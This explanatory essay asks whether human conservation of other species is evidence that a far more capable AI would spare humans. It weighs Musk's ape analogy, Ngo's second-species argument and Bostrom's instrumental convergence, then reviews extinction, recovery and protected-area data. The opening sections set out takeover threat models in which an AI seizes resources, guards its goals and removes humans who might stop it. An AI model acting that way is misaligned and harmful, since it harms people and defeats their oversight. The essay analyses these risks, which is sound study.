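# Human conservation and restraint toward other species as evidence about powerful AI

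## What is the argument from human restraint, and what would count as restraint?

The argument from human restraint uses the way people treat other animals as evidence about how a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would treat people. Humans dominate the planet and have driven many species extinct, yet they have also set land aside for wildlife, passed laws to protect endangered species, stopped most whaling and left Antarctica's minerals in the ground. Some people take this record as evidence that an AI more capable than humans would leave room for them. Others reply that the restraint is limited and came late, and that it comes from feelings that humans happen to have and a machine might lack.

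### The worry about gorillas

Humans and gorillas shared ancestors around ten million years ago and still have almost 98% of their genes in common, as Campanella notes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024). Gorillas now live where humans let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" after them in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he describes it as "the problem of whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

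Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls nearly the same worry the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and build advanced technology. If AIs become better than humans at those tasks and do not want to obey, humanity will drop to second place. Ngo breaks the argument into four claims, any of which a critic could deny: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals; the goals will be misaligned, meaning they aim at outcomes people do not want; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo thinks there is a significant chance of all this unless people make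 a concerted effort to prevent it.

The version of the argument in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), by the research group AI Impacts, relies more on the comparison with animals. It holds that humans tend to get their way in any conflict with other animals over land because they are cognitively more capable. So if something more capable than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them, and a calculator is better than anyone at sums but has no power over people. Human dominance may also owe less to individual brainpower than to culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on.

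These objections all concern how humans came to dominate other species. A defender of the argument from restraint can accept that account and instead dispute the step from "humans will lose control" to "the future will lose most of its value". Gorillas, for example, have no say over their future, but humans protect some of them in national parks.

### Why a capable agent might take everything

The fate of the gorillas does not by itself explain why an AI would want anything that people need. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) offers an explanation based on two kinds of value. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent wants as a means to something else.

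Bostrom's everyday example of a convergent instrumental value is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but a person who lives for their children and a person who dreams of sailing round the world both do it, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of either aim. The children and the voyage are final values. Filing is an instrumental value because it serves those aims, and it is convergent because it serves people whose final values have almost nothing in common.

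Instrumental convergence is the thesis that this pattern holds for intelligent agents in general, so agents with very different final values would find the same means useful. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Resources matter most here because, Bostrom argues, mature technology could make matter and energy useful for almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire as much matter and energy as it could, and to remove anyone who might interfere. People could be in its way because they use matter and energy and because they might try to stop it.

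According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, so we can't assume that a highly intelligent machine would give up a goal like calculating pi for a kinder one.

Bostrom wrote about artificial agents, but if instrumental convergence holds for intelligent agents in general, it should hold for humans too. Zach Freitas-Groff makes this point in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) as a reason to look at what intelligent beings have actually done. Human behavior such as creating national parks is therefore relevant to the argument about AI.

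### The argument in premises

The reply to the worry goes roughly like this:

1. Humans can take almost any resource on which other species depend, and could exterminate most large animals if they set about it.
2. They would gain something by taking more than they do.
3. They nonetheless leave some of it alone, and part of their reason is concern for the animals or places themselves.
4. So an agent can be far more capable than the beings around it and still not take everything from them.
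5. A very capable AI would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other species.
6. So there is some reason to expect that such an AI would leave humans room to live.

If the first three premises hold, the fourth is hard to deny, since a single example is enough to show that something can happen. The sixth follows only if whatever makes humans hold back is also present in the AI, and premise 5 doesn't establish this because it compares only how powerful the parties are.

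Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made the argument several times, always using apes as his example. He gave an early version in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson on 13 April 2023, part of which Fox aired the following Monday, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Musk was announcing an AI that would try to understand the universe. He thought it was unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. Musk said, as quoted by Man of Many, that humanity "could decide to hunt down all the chimpanzees and kill them", but that people are glad chimpanzees exist and aspire to protect their habitats.

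Musk returned to the point in episode *#2404* of The Joe Rogan Experience, dated 31 October 2025. In Speak's transcript, he tells Rogan that humans could annihilate all chimps and gorillas if they chose to, but don't. He concedes that people have encroached on the apes' environment, but says they try to preserve the habitats, and that in a good scenario an AI would do the same with humans.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe, yet this has not led them to expand the chimpanzees' range. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans. Musk said he hoped an AI "with the right values" would do much more for humans than that.

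That condition matters because Musk does not think just any capable AI would protect people, and he has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same animals. In a 2018 interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* covers, he said that humans, once they were much smarter than other primates, "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He compared what was left of the apes' jungle to a big cage, and called this one possible outcome for people.

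Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended a more modest version of the argument, in which an AI would only have to care about humans slightly for them to survive.

### A test for restraint

Premise 3 is the one that history can check, but only if "leaving something alone" has a definite meaning. Here restraint means leaving unused a resource that one could take and would gain from, for a reason other than one's own later gain. An act has to meet four conditions:

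1. The agent could take the resource.
2. The agent would gain by taking it.
3. The agent leaves it.
4. The agent's reason is something other than its own later gain.

Imagine a family that fishes a mountain lake for a living. The eels in the deepest part of the lake would sell well, but the family's nets don't reach them. This is incapacity, and a longer net would end it. The family could easily gather the snails on the rocks by the shore but never does, because nobody buys snails. This is indifference, and it protects the snails until somebody finds a use for them, or for the rocks. The family also throws back young trout, because they will be worth more next year. This is prudent management, and the family would keep the young trout if it were about to move away.

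The lake also has a char that lives nowhere else. It is easy to catch and restaurants pay well for it, but the family leaves it alone because they think the species should continue to exist. Only the char benefits from restraint.

Counting the animals in the lake would not distinguish these cases, so a species' survival is weak evidence that anyone spared it. Freitas-Groff collected benchmarks for the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears, including the loss of large animals soon after humans arrived and projections of future mammal extinctions. The figures range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7% or about 0.5%, depending on the kind of average. By these figures most species survive, but presumably nobody wanted anything from a great many of the survivors. Freitas-Groff concluded that the more one relies on humans' effect on animals as a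 guide, the more one should worry about AI.

The second condition also excludes cases where an agent leaves resources alone because taking them isn't worth the effort. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways of gathering resources may be in this position. A mining company is in the same position if it stays out of a remote mountain range because the ore would not cover the cost of the road, even if it tells its shareholders that it is protecting wildlife.

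The fourth is the strictest. The anthropologists Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie, for instance, require only that a practice conserves and that people designed it to do so, which would include the case of the young trout. The stricter rule seems right for a question about AI, because an AI's prudence would protect people only while they were useful to it. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years because cooperation got it more digits. Bostrom writes that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more digits from destroying them.

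Some cases are hard to classify. Someone who protects a forest because knowing it exists makes them happy does get something out of it. If that counted as gain, nothing would count as restraint, so it is sensible to distinguish wanting the forest to exist (a final value) from wanting what it brings in, such as fees from tourists. Promises are harder to classify. Bostrom mentions that an agent might refrain from developing a technology because of a binding commitment, even when developing it had become convenient. Whether that is restraint depends on why the agent keeps its word, and governments that sign treaties rarely have only one reason.

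Musk's case for a curious AI does rather badly on the test. An AI that kept humans around to see what they would do next would value understanding as its final goal and humans as a supply of information, which puts them in the same position as the trout. Patel asked why such an AI would not prefer to turn people into something more interesting. Musk's other reason was that eliminating humanity would yield only a minuscule number of extra robots or solar cells, which puts people closer to the position of the snails. Either reason might well lead an AI to leave people in peace for a long time. But if concern for the animals themselves is what keeps chimpanzee reserves going, neither reason is equivalent to that concern. Musk also hopes that an AI would care about human happiness. That would pass the test, though somebody would have to build that concern in.

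### Where the restraint might come from

If people do sometimes show restraint in the strict sense, we need to know what causes it. The main candidates are intelligence, wealth and evolved values, and they lead to very different expectations about AI.

Suppose human restraint toward animals comes from intelligence, so that people who think hard enough see that an animal's interests matter, and better thinkers see it more clearly. An AI should then treat people better than people treat gorillas, and should become safer as it becomes more capable. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly contradicts this. He lists "benevolent concern for others" among the values that people associate with wisdom but cannot assume a superintelligence will have. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction and planning, and an agent could excel at both without ever grasping moral facts, even if such facts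 exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. This shows only that a ruthless superintelligence is possible, not how likely it is. Historical evidence that people reasoned their way into sparing animals would be some reason to think it less likely.

A more deflating explanation is that people hold back when they are rich enough to lose little by it. The fishing family would eat the char in a famine. Each further unit of a resource usually adds less value than the one before, so a rich agent gives up little by leaving some of it, and an AI with the resources of other planets could spare the Earth by giving up a tiny fraction of what it owned. But the agent still needs a reason to give up even that little. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again.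 Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent carries on as long as it has nothing better to do. So if wealth explains restraint, a rich AI would be generous only if it already wanted humans to live, at least a little, and perhaps not in its early days, when it was still poor or had rivals to beat. Among humans, we would expect restraint to rise with income.

The last possibility is that people protect animals because of feelings that evolved for other purposes, such as tenderness toward infants or concern for their own reputation. In that case we would expect them to favour pandas over freshwater mussels, however much the mussels benefit the river. Bostrom thinks an intelligent alien might share some of these motives, since it too would have evolved, while an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". The human record would then offer little reassurance,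 because an AI would show restraint only if its developers had given it similar motives or it had acquired them by accident in training.

Bostrom allowed that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives if the copying did not corrupt them. Today's leading models are not copies of brains, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a fair part of it by people who are fond of animals. It is unclear how much of that fondness the models acquire as they learn to write about it.

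## What have humans destroyed, and what have they saved?

Most species alive in 1500 are still alive, but many have dwindled while people and their livestock have multiplied. Conservation has brought some species back from very low numbers, and researchers can roughly estimate how many would have died out without it.

### Recorded extinctions

Extinction counts usually come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. The list's main categories, from best to worst, are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. "Threatened" covers Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered.

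The IUCN Red List covered 180,090 species after its update of 3 December 2026, and 50,633 of them were threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620. The number of threatened species rose by almost 2,000, but their share stayed at about 28%, so most of the increase probably comes from more species being assessed.

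Far fewer species have gone extinct. The July 2026 version of the Red List had 951 extinct species (Grupo de Diarios América, *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies*, 2026), about 0.5% of those assessed by then. Mammals have lost a larger share. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* reports 80 mammal species lost since 1500, compared with roughly 5,700 still living. That count excludes more than 250 extinct species known only from older remains, some from the Ice Age.

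These counts are minimums, because a species has to be known to science before anyone can list it as extinct, and IUCN has assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals (Mongabay, *A slowdown, not salvation*, 2025). To correct for this gap, Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine extrapolated from land snails in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022) and estimated that 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly two million known species may have died out since 1500.

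Estimates of the extinction rate depend heavily on what one assumes about unassessed species. Biologists measure extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that one species in a million dies out each year. If we spread the 951 recorded extinctions over the species IUCN has assessed, the rate since 1500 is about 10. If we spread them over all two million known species, as though every unassessed one had survived, it drops to about 0.9. The estimate from land snails is 150 to 260. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites that same range, along with a background rate of 0.1 to 1 for times before human influence. The 0.9 figure is close to that background rate, but hardly anyone would defend the assumption behind it. The conservation organisation WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* puts the rate of documented extinctions at 100 or more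 times the background rate.

### Have extinctions slowed down?

In 2025, Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona tested the common claim that extinctions are speeding up. They examined when, where and why 912 plant and animal species died out over the past 500 years. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports their main finding that extinctions of plants, arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have declined since.

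The 912 species were an unrepresentative sample of life on Earth. Nearly two-thirds lived only on islands, and three-quarters of the continental losses were in rivers and lakes. On islands, the usual cause of extinction was the rats, pigs and goats that people had brought with them. Restraint in the strict sense would not have saved many of these species, because people wanted nothing from them and killed them by not paying attention to what their ships carried.

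In a companion paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have died out since 1500, or 0.45% of the genera that IUCN has assessed at least in part. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

Wiens and Saban offer several explanations for the slowdown. Conservation has demonstrably slowed the loss of birds and mammals, which make up most of the lost genera. The most vulnerable genera may also have already died out, leaving hardier ones behind. IUCN can take a long time to list a species as extinct, though Wiens and Saban doubt that this delay can account for a slowdown lasting over a century. Only conservation would support the argument from restraint, because a slowdown caused by running out of vulnerable genera would not be evidence about how people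 behave.

Robert Cowie, one of the biologists behind the land-snail estimate, had objected to an earlier paper by Wiens. Playing down a mass extinction, Cowie wrote, as quoted in The Spectator Australia, "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". That may be so, but this worry is about how people will use the claim, not whether it is true. Saban shares some of the worry, and told Stolte that the study should not give anyone "a carte blanche" to deny that human activity threatens many species.

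One better reply is that past extinctions are a poor guide to future ones, as Saban and Wiens say themselves. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and are losing their habitat, and a mainland species may shrink and fragment for a long time before it dies out. A low extinction rate now is therefore compatible with a high one later. Another reply is that a "mass extinction", which usually means the loss of about 75% of species, can take thousands of years. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, a preprint from April 2026, calculates that such a loss would take between 2,604 and 34,808 years at modern rates. It gives 12,000 to 108,000 years for the extinction at the end of the Permian, so present losses could be slow by human standards and still be on course for a catastrophe.

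Wiens and Saban think that losing a species found on one small island might have trivial consequences for people, but that people should prevent it anyway because all living things have inherent value. In the terms of the previous section, they hold the survival of species as a final value. How many people agree with them, and how much those people would pay to prevent extinctions, is a separate question.

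### Fewer wild animals, more livestock

A species can survive with very few members, so extinction counts miss most of what has happened to animals. The Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with WWF, is the best-known attempt to measure changes in population size. Its 2026 edition gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 across 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians.

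Newspapers often report the index's 73% average decline as the loss of 73% of the world's wildlife. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that this is wrong because the index averages the rates at which populations change, whatever their size, and uses a geometric mean.

Imagine a marsh that had 200 frogs and 10,000 geese in 1970. By 2022 there are only 12 frogs, which is 0.06 times the old number, but the geese have risen to 12,150, which is 1.215 times the old number. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

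√(0.06 × 1.215) = √0.0729 = 0.27

The two populations have declined by an average of 73%, yet the marsh has 19% more animals than it had in 1970.

Now suppose that the frogs rise to 243 and the geese crash to 600. The two ratios are the same as before, so the average decline is still 73%, but this time the marsh has lost about 92% of its animals. The index cannot distinguish between the two marshes. (The real calculation is more complicated, because few populations have records going back to 1970 and researchers give some populations more weight than others.)

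In a geometric mean, a population that doubles and one that halves cancel out. That is appropriate if we care about populations rather than the total number of animals, but it also lets a few collapses pull the average down a long way. Of the populations in the index, 50% were declining, 43% increasing and 7% stable. Ritchie also warns against reading much into changes between editions. The average decline was 69% in the 2022 edition and 73% in the 2024 edition, but nearly all of the difference came from adding and removing data.

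Weight gives a more useful sense of how people have divided up the planet than either measure. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defends the group's 2023 estimate that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and marine mammals about 40 million, while people weigh about 390 million and livestock about 630 million. Critics had used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for 158 wild species alone. Greenspoon and colleagues replied that about 85% of this came from ten species, and that the method implied far more animals than specialists think exist. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with people, since even 55 million tonnes is only about a twentieth of the combined weight of people and livestock.

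In 2025 the same group extended the estimates back to 1850, when wild mammals on land and at sea had a total weight of around 200 million tonnes, about as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. The total for wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while the total for people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1.1 billion tonnes.

Figures for earlier periods are much less certain. In one popular comparison, the total mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, rises from about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon before the great prehistoric extinctions to about 0.17 billion now. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the media and campaigners have largely ignored how uncertain the prehistoric number is.

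If the comparison is even roughly right, the Earth supports more large mammals by weight than it did before people spread across it, but they are different mammals. People took over the grass and the land for cattle. This fits Bostrom's account of the danger from a powerful agent better than the extinction counts do: the weaker party loses out because somebody else has a use for what it lives on, and it may well survive as a species on whatever is left.

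### What would have happened anyway

A species can decline and still be better off than if nobody had helped it, so trends alone don't show how much conservation has achieved. Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the action (the counterfactual). They can only estimate this, and every method has weaknesses.

One way to estimate what conservation has achieved is to recalculate a trend without its successes. The Red List Index tracks how the extinction risk of a whole group changes as its species move between categories. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* describes a comparison for land vertebrates between the real index and a version that leaves out improvements due to conservation. Only 68 of the 928 genuine category changes between 1980 and 2008 were improvements, and conservation was responsible for 64 of them. Without those 64, the overall deterioration would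 have been at least a fifth greater. For birds, conservation between 1988 and 2008 had the same effect as preventing 39 species from each moving one category closer to extinction.

This method undercounts. If rangers keep a rhino population steady for twenty years, its category doesn't change, and the calculation gives them no credit.

Bolam and colleagues (2021) tried to capture such cases. They gathered information on birds and mammals that had come close to extinction and asked specialists how likely each species was to have died out if nobody had acted. They concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions since 1993, when the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, took effect. Over the same period, 10 bird and 5 mammal species went extinct or very probably did.

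If the prevented losses had happened, the total would have been 43 on the low estimate (15 actual plus 28 prevented) and 63 on the high estimate (15 plus 48), or 2.9 to 4.2 times the actual number.

The answer rests on opinion, which is an obvious weakness, because people who know a rare bird well may be inclined to think that efforts to save it mattered. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* nonetheless calls the result "almost certainly an underestimate", because Bolam and colleagues counted only clear cases. They left out species that conservation had helped before they became critically rare, and obscure species that survived because somebody protected their forest.

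Saving 28 to 48 species in about three decades is an achievement, but it is a small number next to 50,633 threatened species, and help doesn't reach every species that needs it. *Inevitable fates?*, a study from November 2026, identified 147 bird and mammal species whose wild population was below 50 at some point after 1950. Of the 141 that could be analysed, 57% received some form of conservation attention, often just the legal protection of an area. Although these species were in obvious need, only 36% got direct help, such as captive breeding, moving animals to new sites or controlling predators.

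Langhammer and colleagues (2024) examined whether particular types of conservation action work, a question on which the index and the experts offer little evidence. They pooled 186 studies in a meta-analysis. The studies contained 665 trials, each of which compared what happened under a conservation measure with what happened without it, for example at similar sites where nobody had intervened. In two-thirds of the trials, the measure improved the state of biodiversity or at least slowed its decline. Removing invasive species, restoring habitats and managing protected areas did especially well, and the largest measurable gains were on islands, Mongabay reports.

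This is stronger evidence than expert opinion because the trials include a comparison. But "worked" here includes cases where decline slowed but didn't stop. The trials also weren't a random sample of the places where animals are in trouble. They come from places where someone was willing to pay for conservation and for measuring the results. A two-thirds success rate in these trials therefore doesn't mean that conservation is rescuing two-thirds of threatened nature.

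People also can't save every species just by backing off. Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025), in *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, modelled about 10,000 bird species and found that ending all threats at once across at least half of each species' range would prevent only half of the extinctions they project from those threats. Some birds are already so reduced in number that restraint alone would come too late, and they need breeding programmes or other active help.

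### The Arabian oryx

The Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, is one of the clearest examples of people undoing damage they caused to a species. Uncontrolled hunting wiped it out in the wild, where the last one was shot in 1972, according to Scientific American's *Arabian Oryx Makes History as First Species to Be Upgraded*. Several countries bred the surviving captive animals and released their descendants. IUCN describes the oryx as the first large mammal to return to the wild through breeding programmes that crossed borders.

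By June 2011 there were about 1,000 Arabian oryx in the wild, and IUCN moved the species from Endangered to Vulnerable. No species that had been extinct in the wild had ever improved that far. In its update of 3 December 2026, IUCN moved the oryx to Near Threatened, so it is no longer classed as threatened. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, gives the wild population as more than 1,200 mature animals, and Hooray News reports that they live in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. The Saudi news site Ajel reports 3,064 in Saudi Arabia alone. That count covers individuals at 11 sites, whereas IUCN counts only mature animals living in the wild, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

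The effect of captive breeding is unusually clear for the oryx. No wild oryx were left to recover on their own, so without captive breeding the wild population today would be zero.

It is less clear whether the oryx is a case of restraint. People could have kept hunting the released animals, and hunters would presumably have enjoyed it, so a hunting ban that holds does mean giving something up. Breeding a herd for decades also costs money. But the ban protects an animal that hunters had already wiped out in the wild, and people lose little by giving up a hunt with nothing left to catch. Leaving the desert to the oryx would be a harder sacrifice, and people have not made it. Building and overgrazing still threaten the oryx, as do worsening droughts.

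The sei whale's status improved in the same update as the oryx's, and IUCN had already moved 20 species into safer categories in October 2025, according to Mongabay's *20 animal species on the road to recovery* (2025). The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, fell to about 300 animals after cats and foxes spread into its range. Predator control and captive breeding have brought it back to between 2,000 and 3,000.

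### Losses in the same years

The December update also included the first comprehensive global assessment of freshwater molluscs, which found 44% of 5,586 species threatened. About 2.2% are extinct, compared with 0.4% of other freshwater animals. Mussels and snails attract less public attention than antelopes, and they also live in water that people want to use. In Indonesia, African swine fever pushed the Sulawesi babirusa, a wild pig, from Vulnerable directly to Critically Endangered. Earlier in the year, IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) reported that fur seal numbers had halved since 2000 as food became scarcer.

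Some species are in danger because people have only just found a reason to disturb them. The July 2026 update covered 201 species of mollusc that live around hot springs on the ocean floor, some of them 5,000 metres down, and found 125 at risk from deep-sea mining. For most of history they needed no protection because nobody could reach them or had a use for the seabed, much as the snails on the shore of the imaginary lake were safe until somebody wanted the rocks.

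*Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, a 2025 study of over 67,000 animal species, credits conservation with 71.1% of the improvements in the status of birds and mammals and other causes with 5.5%; the rest had no clear explanation. But six times more species were declining than improving, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of the study, *Conservation efforts are bringing species back from the brink*. Bringing back an antelope takes a captive herd and a few governments willing to enforce a hunting ban. Most threatened species, however, are losing their habitat, often to farms and buildings, and saving them would mean asking many people to give up land they use.

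## How much land, sea and money do humans give up for other species?

Governments have restricted the use of a good deal of land and water. In August 2026, protected and other conserved areas covered 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of its sea, according to Protected Planet, the official database. Some of these areas are closed to nearly all human use, but in others people can still use natural resources under certain rules, so the total area doesn't measure how much people have given up.

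### What the official figures include

A protected area is a place that people manage for long-term conservation, by law or by other effective means. IUCN sorts protected areas into six categories, from I to VI, with more human activity allowed as the number rises. The official totals also include "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places outside protected areas whose management is good for wildlife in the long run. Without them, coverage drops to 17.36% of land and 9.81% of the sea. Some of them would fail the test for restraint because people manage them for their own benefit. For example, a city might keep a forest standing so that its drinking water stays clean.

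In December 2022, governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to conserve at least 30% of land and 30% of the sea by 2030. Their targets for 2020 had been 17% and 10%. They reached the 10% target for the sea in April 2026, six years late, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). The conserved share of the sea had grown by about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2024. To reach 30% by the end of 2030, it would have to grow by about 4.6 points a year, more than six times as fast.

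National plans don't come close to that. O'Donnell and Pike, in *30×30 is within reach*, expect coverage of 27% on land and only 12% at sea by 2030, even if governments do everything they have planned. (They put today's land coverage at 20%, a little above the official figure.)

Governments set 23 nature targets in 2022 and formally reviewed their progress for the first time in October 2026, at a UN conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The world is off track on the targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Dwyer's *COP17* (2026) cites the UN report behind the review, which found that countries are falling short on 22 of the 23 targets and, by the main indicators, are a quarter of the way to the 30% target. The conference responded with the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities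 for the years to 2030.

### How much of the sea is closed to fishing?

Marine scientists call an area "fully or highly protected" if its rules allow no extraction, or only light extraction with little total impact. About 3.3% of the ocean met that standard in March 2026, according to Mongabay (2026), so the share closed to all fishing is probably somewhat smaller. O'Donnell and Pike write that bottom trawlers and industrial fleets still fish in many of the other areas that governments count toward the target.

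The two measures can differ widely. In June 2025, for example, French Polynesia announced that it would protect all 4.8 million square kilometres of its waters, which would make them the world's largest marine protected area. Mongabay reports that the plan bans extractive fishing and mining in just over 1 million square kilometres, a bit more than a fifth of the total.

Still, 3.3% of the ocean is about 12 million square kilometres, an area larger than Canada, and at least some of it contains fish that people want. The United States recently decided to allow commercial fishing in four large, highly protected marine reserves in the Pacific. If the decisions survive legal challenges, they could cut the strictly protected share of the ocean by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, according to *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026). The decisions suggest that somebody did give something up when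 the reserves were closed to fishing. They also show that one government can undo a large part of the world's strict ocean protection.

The high seas, the waters that belong to no country, are the least protected part of the ocean. They make up over 60% of its surface, but protected and conserved areas cover only 1.66% of them. Governments had no general procedure for creating reserves there until the High Seas Treaty came into force in January 2026. By 1 June, 89 countries had joined, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Life below water* (2026), but they will not hold their first formal meeting until January 2027.

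On land, too, official protection does not guarantee that habitat survives. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) cites an assessment of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, 73% of which lost some habitat between 2003 and 2019. The losses totalled about 1.14 million square kilometres, equivalent to roughly 5% of the land that governments protect today. Areas in categories I and II, the strictest, lost less than the others. Their rules may not be the reason, because strict reserves also tend to be in places where few people want to cut down the forest.

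### Reserves tend to be high, steep and remote

Conservationists have long joked that governments protect "rock and ice". Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, tested this in 147 countries. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and fitted a statistical model that used each square's elevation, slope, distance from roads and cities, suitability for farming and number of species to predict whether it was in a protected area. If a country had placed its reserves at random, none of these features would have helped predict which squares were protected.

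The table shows how many countries had a significant bias in each direction.

| Protected land, compared with the rest of the country | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
|---|---|---|
| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Worse for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Richer in species | 50 | 80 |

The first four biases are far too lopsided to be due to chance. The evidence on farmland is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 76 to 56 would occur about one time in ten if countries were equally likely to lean either way. The last row is perhaps the most awkward for conservationists, since more countries favour their species-poor regions than their species-rich ones.

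Joppa and Pfaff also found that categories I and II lie on higher, steeper and more remote land than the looser categories do. Governments therefore tend to apply their strictest rules where there is the least activity to forbid. In an exploratory check, Joppa and Pfaff found no link between the size of a country's economy and the strength of these biases.

An agent shows restraint only if it would gain by taking the resource. Economists measure what an agent gives up by its opportunity cost, the value of the best use it forgoes. The opportunity cost of protecting a wheat field is the value of the wheat it would have grown, but a government that makes a glacier a national park may give up almost nothing.

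Remote reserves can still be evidence of restraint, because the opportunity cost of keeping them can rise. *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas* describes that cost as comparatively low "at least at the time of their establishment". If someone later builds a road nearby or finds a use for the minerals, a government that keeps the reserve closed is showing restraint, even if it was indifferent to the land at first. The bias toward remote land is also only a tendency. The National Wildlife Refuge System in the United States mostly occupies lower, more fertile land than average, because its managers choose sites that breeding birds need. Joppa and Pfaff also used data from 2007, and noted that much of the recent growth was in less strictly protected categories, which lie closer to roads and cities.

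### Does a reserve change anything?

Location bias makes it easy to overestimate what reserves achieve. Suppose a park on a steep mountain lost 2% of its forest in ten years, while the lowlands around it lost 20%. The park seems to have prevented a loss of 18 percentage points. But if equally steep and remote mountains without protection lost only 5%, the park prevented a loss of 3 points, and the terrain accounts for the other 15.

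Comparing the park with similar mountains is called matching. Researchers look for unprotected plots that resemble those inside a reserve in every measurable way that might affect deforestation. They use what happened on the unprotected plots to estimate what would have happened in the reserve without protection. The method can still mislead if the plots differ in some way that nobody measured. For instance, a government may have left land out of the reserve because a logging company had already asked for it.

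*Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* matches protected plots across the country with unprotected plots of similar elevation, slope, climate, suitability for farming, access to cities, population and initial land cover, among other things. The researchers found that strict reserves reduced forest cover loss by 25% compared with similar unprotected land. The measured effect was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.14, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

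If the estimate is about right, Ethiopia's strict reserves do restrain people, though much less than the word "strict" suggests.

A reserve that stops all clearing inside its boundary may push some of it next door, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a forest and its neighbour would each lose 100 hectares without protection. The government protects the first forest and nobody cuts there, but some of the loggers move next door, where the loss rises to 160 hectares. Protection has saved 40 hectares overall (200 minus 160). A researcher who used the neighbouring forest as the comparison would put the saving at 160, four times the true figure, because this method adds the 60 hectares of displaced clearing to the saving instead of subtracting them.

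*Impact of protected areas on deforestation in Madagascar from 2000 to 2023*, a study plan, describes one way to test for leakage. The researchers plan to compare deforestation in three rings around each reserve, from 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 20 kilometres out, with deforestation on land more than 20 kilometres away. Extra deforestation in the rings would indicate leakage. Less deforestation would indicate that the reserve's benefit spreads beyond its boundary, perhaps because rangers deter loggers across the whole district. This method can't detect damage that moves to another country through trade.

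### Conservation spending as a share of world output

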